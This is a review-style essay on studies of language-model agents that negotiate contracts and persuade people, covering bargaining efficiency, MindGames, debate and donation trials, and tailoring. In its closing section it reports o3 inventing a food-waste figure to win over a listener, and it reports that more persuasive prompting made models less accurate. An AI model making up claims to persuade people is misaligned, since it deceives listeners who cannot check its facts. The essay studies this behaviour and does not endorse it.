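Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer that knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that did not. The prompts gave both agents the profit formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand.

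In Liang and Xu's study, the strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay, and the weakest achieved 91.0 per cent. The weakest accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Li and colleagues' results look much worse, but their task was different because their agents had to discover what their partners wanted. Liang and Xu's agents knew how to calculate both sides' profits and were uncertain only about demand.

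Even strong models bargained slowly. Across all models, agreement took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic equilibrium. At the experiment's discount rates, delay cost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible profit.

The division of profit depended on the model's developer. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40 per cent of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was also the weakest seller against other companies' models. The sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' main experiment may therefore have been generous partly because the experiment used Qwen, although DeepSeek sellers behaved similarly.

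Agents have also traded real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Claude models interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated on their behalf without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

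The ruby sales fit the finding that opening prices matter, but Anthropic did not measure what the agents knew about each other, so Opus may have understood buyers better or may only have asked for more. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Liang and Xu, by contrast, found that the patience level stated in the prompt influenced how agents divided the profit more than any other factor they varied. Telling an agent how much it loses by waiting may affect its offers more than telling it what bargaining style to use.

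People whose agents did worse did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Li and colleagues' transcripts also read like successful negotiations, and readers can see the lost value only by comparing the deal with the alternatives. *BazaarBench* (2026) similarly checks agents' claims in simulated marketplaces against records of who owns an item, what condition it is in and what the agent has already promised.

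## Persuasion by language models with and without a model of the listener

Language models have become very good at changing people's minds, although in negotiations they often fail to use information they have about the other side. They may be responding to each listener's beliefs and wishes without stating them, or persuading people may take less knowledge of the listener than Kraus and colleagues assumed.

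### Predicting a belief and planning to change one

Psychologists often test theory of mind by asking where Sally will look for her marble if she puts it in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that a language model could answer correctly just by learning that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. They wanted to test a harder ability, planning theory of mind, which is working out how to change what someone believes or wants so that they act differently. For example, a player who has to make Sally look in the wrong place must move the marble while she is out of the room.

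Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared the two abilities directly. They gave six models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room, which the models pursued by moving people and objects around. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. When the goal involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth of its odds of answering every question about a matching story correctly, while GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The characters only watched what happened, so the models never had to find out what a character already believed or wanted.

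### A game in which saying too much loses

In MindGames, a game that Moore and colleagues designed, a persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, for example on the regulation of language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the listener to choose a particular proposal. The listener knows only five and picks the proposal that looks best by its own values.

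In the original game, the listener is a program that accepts every fact it is told as true. It truthfully answers questions about its knowledge and preferences, but doesn't volunteer information.

Suppose the listener likes safety, speed and trust equally, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. The listener knows that A raises safety but lowers trust, that B does not affect safety, and that C raises trust and does not affect speed. With one point for each improvement and minus one for each deterioration, the listener's scores are:

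| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The program keeps its earlier choice in a tie, so praising A is not enough. The persuader must also mention C's effect on safety, then stop before describing B.

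A persuader without a model of the listener does not know which facts are new to the listener or whether they will help. If this listener disliked fast development, the same two facts would leave A with a score of −1, and the listener would stay with C. Disclosing everything always fails, because the researchers chose the proposals so that a fully informed listener rejects the persuader's favourite.

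Luck rarely helps either. Two of the nine facts are needed, two do harm and five make no difference. If a persuader picks a fact at random $n$ times, with repeats allowed, there are $9^n$ equally likely sequences of picks. The share of them that win is

$$\frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}.$$

Here $7^n$ counts the sequences that avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting $6^n$ for each needed fact removes the sequences that lack it, and adding $5^n$ corrects for the sequences that lack both, which were subtracted twice. The result is highest at six picks, at about 7.5 per cent.

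### Asking before telling

In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the listener knows and wants, and in the other it has to ask. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o1-preview persuaded the program in 78 per cent of games when it could see this information. When the information was hidden, its success rate was no higher than the 10 per cent allowed for luck.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and added human listeners. In one experiment, the listeners played a role with assigned values, and in another they acted on their own views. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

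| Listener | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, visible | o3, hidden | o3, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own views | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 was much better than people at working out which facts to disclose when it could see the listener's values and knowledge. When these were hidden, it tended to disclose too much. It asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. In one conversation, o3 opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up development and raise public trust. It didn't ask how the listener felt about these outcomes until its fourth message, and then learned that the listener disliked both.

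Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 associates situations with arguments that tend to work in them, whereas people can model how a listener's beliefs and wishes cause its choices. They acknowledge that weak planning over several steps, or the program's unhelpful replies, could also explain the result.

The 2025 experiments give some support to the planning explanation. Hinting to o1-preview that it might want to ask questions did not improve its results. But when Moore and colleagues made it choose between asking and disclosing at every turn, it won 80 per cent of 20 games with hidden information. It could evidently collect and use the information, but seldom did so unprompted. Both models are also several generations old, and GPT-5's results in Slater and colleagues' tasks suggest that newer ones may plan better.

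### Why human listeners were easier

With human listeners, o3 persuaded at least as often as people did, even when the listener's views were hidden, although its lead in those games could be due to chance. It asked, on average, less than one question per game.

Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same messages. In the role-play experiment with hidden information, the program would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 per cent of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So the messages succeeded for reasons other than disclosing the right facts.

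One reason is that people volunteered what they wanted to know or achieve, so the persuader did not have to ask. People may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program stuck to its first choice. Judged by their assigned values, people's choices were never worse than the program's and were better in 19 per cent of games, so they were not simply making mistakes. Persuaders could also try to change what a listener valued, as when o3 argued in one game that tight safety controls often hide problems.

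The figures for listeners with their own views are less reliable. The researchers discarded about 60 per cent of the completed games because the listener's first choice did not match their survey answers, and o3's 94 per cent comes from only 18 games.

### Debaters and canvassers

Larger trials confirm that language models can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems and human experts argued for policies in text chats with members of the public. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

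In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It still exchanged as many messages with each listener as before, so it had as much opportunity to learn about them, but the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation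 in how persuasive they were. The restriction changed length, speed and content together, so it does not prove that the claims themselves made the difference. But the AI's understanding of the listener does not easily explain the result.

The effect on opinions also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who answered again. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and found that the earlier persuasion had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

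### Does tailoring help?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people. Some models received the listener's opinion and reasons at the start, and others were trained on personal data such as age and party. This personalization added 0.43 points on average to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two techniques that depend on the individual listener did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

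Some researchers still consider tailoring decisive, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes this as the consensus. It cites a 2025 trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuasion than human debaters without it. That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the difference between GPT-4 and people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites the same trial but adds that other large studies found tailoring had little benefit over strong general prompts. The evidence is also limited, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised the messages.

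In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two studies that also tested the effect of tailoring an appeal to the wrong audience. People and GPT-4.5 wrote short donation appeals for 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw some appeals written for their own group, some for an opposite group and some for no particular group. One study found that appeals aimed at the wrong group were less persuasive, and the other found that appeals aimed at the right group were more persuasive. Both studies tailored appeals by demographic group, which is weak evidence of what an individual believes about a charity.

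### An implicit model, or little need for one

These trials test the value of giving a model information about the listener in advance. A chatbot without a profile still receives the listener's messages, and may form an internal representation of the listener that never appears in its text. Wentao Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could read the beliefs of characters in a story from a language model's internal activity, and that altering this activity changed the model's answers about those beliefs. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. This could be because GPT-4o adapted to the listener, or because a conversation has room for more arguments.

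An agent's model of its opponent is easier to study when the agent writes it down. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had Claude agents play poker against each other and let some keep notes between hands. Only the agents with notes developed explicit models of their opponents, such as that one player folds under pressure, and used them to choose when to bluff. However, the researchers judged this largely from the notes, so the other agents could still have had implicit models. The notes described opponents' tendencies correctly 55 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

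The evidence so far suggests that language models can represent a listener's mental state, but that their success in persuading people depends little on doing so. A persuader that does not know which claim will win a listener over can compensate by making many claims. If each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37.

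An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing one line of a conversation, much as Li and colleagues changed one detail at a time in their questionnaires. In one version of a chat about tuition fees, the listener would say they care most about fairness, and in the other, about cost. The model would write the next message in each version, and both messages would have the same number of words and claims. Researchers would then show both messages to people who care most about fairness and to people who care most about cost.

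If the two messages make the same case, the model is not using what the listener said. If they differ but work equally well on both groups, the model is adapting its messages, but this doesn't make them more persuasive. If each works better on the group it was written for, the model's representation of the listener is helping it persuade. To test whether the network has such a representation implicitly, researchers could keep the conversation the same, alter the internal activity that represents the listener's concern, and see whether the message changes.

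### Listeners that check

Moore and colleagues expect people to persuade better than models like o3 when listeners think carefully about what they hear. A bargaining agent that checks claims would be such a listener, so a model's success in persuading the public may not carry over to it.

In the 2026 trials, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one MindGames conversation about school lunches, o3 told a human listener that a wider menu would increase food waste by 15 to 20 per cent, a figure the game had not supplied, and the listener came to agree with its proposal. An agent that asked for evidence could have rejected the figure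 and trusted o3 less afterwards.

Extra claims can also do harm in a negotiation, just as the buyer with the stopped production line risked a higher price by explaining its urgency. Suppose each claim has a 5 per cent chance of winning the other side over and a separate 5 per cent chance of ruining the deal. The chance of at least one success and no disaster is then

$$0.95^n - 0.90^n,$$

which is 26 per cent with 12 claims but only 13 per cent with 37. An agent in this position needs to know which facts to leave out, as in MindGames.

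The stakes also differ. Participants in the opinion trials gave up nothing by agreeing, and those in the donation trial gave up at most £1. A supplier that agrees to a lower price earns less on every order, and has little reason to reveal what it wants or to break a tie in the buyer's favour.

The program in MindGames only partly resembles such an agent. It ignores rhetoric, but it accepts every fact without checking, and the researchers prevented persuaders from misreporting the facts. Many real bargaining agents will be language models, and in the tests described earlier, an ordinary language model playing a listener was swayed even by a deliberately naive persuader. A persuader that relies on saying a lot might therefore still do well against them, unless their designers add a separate step that checks each claim.
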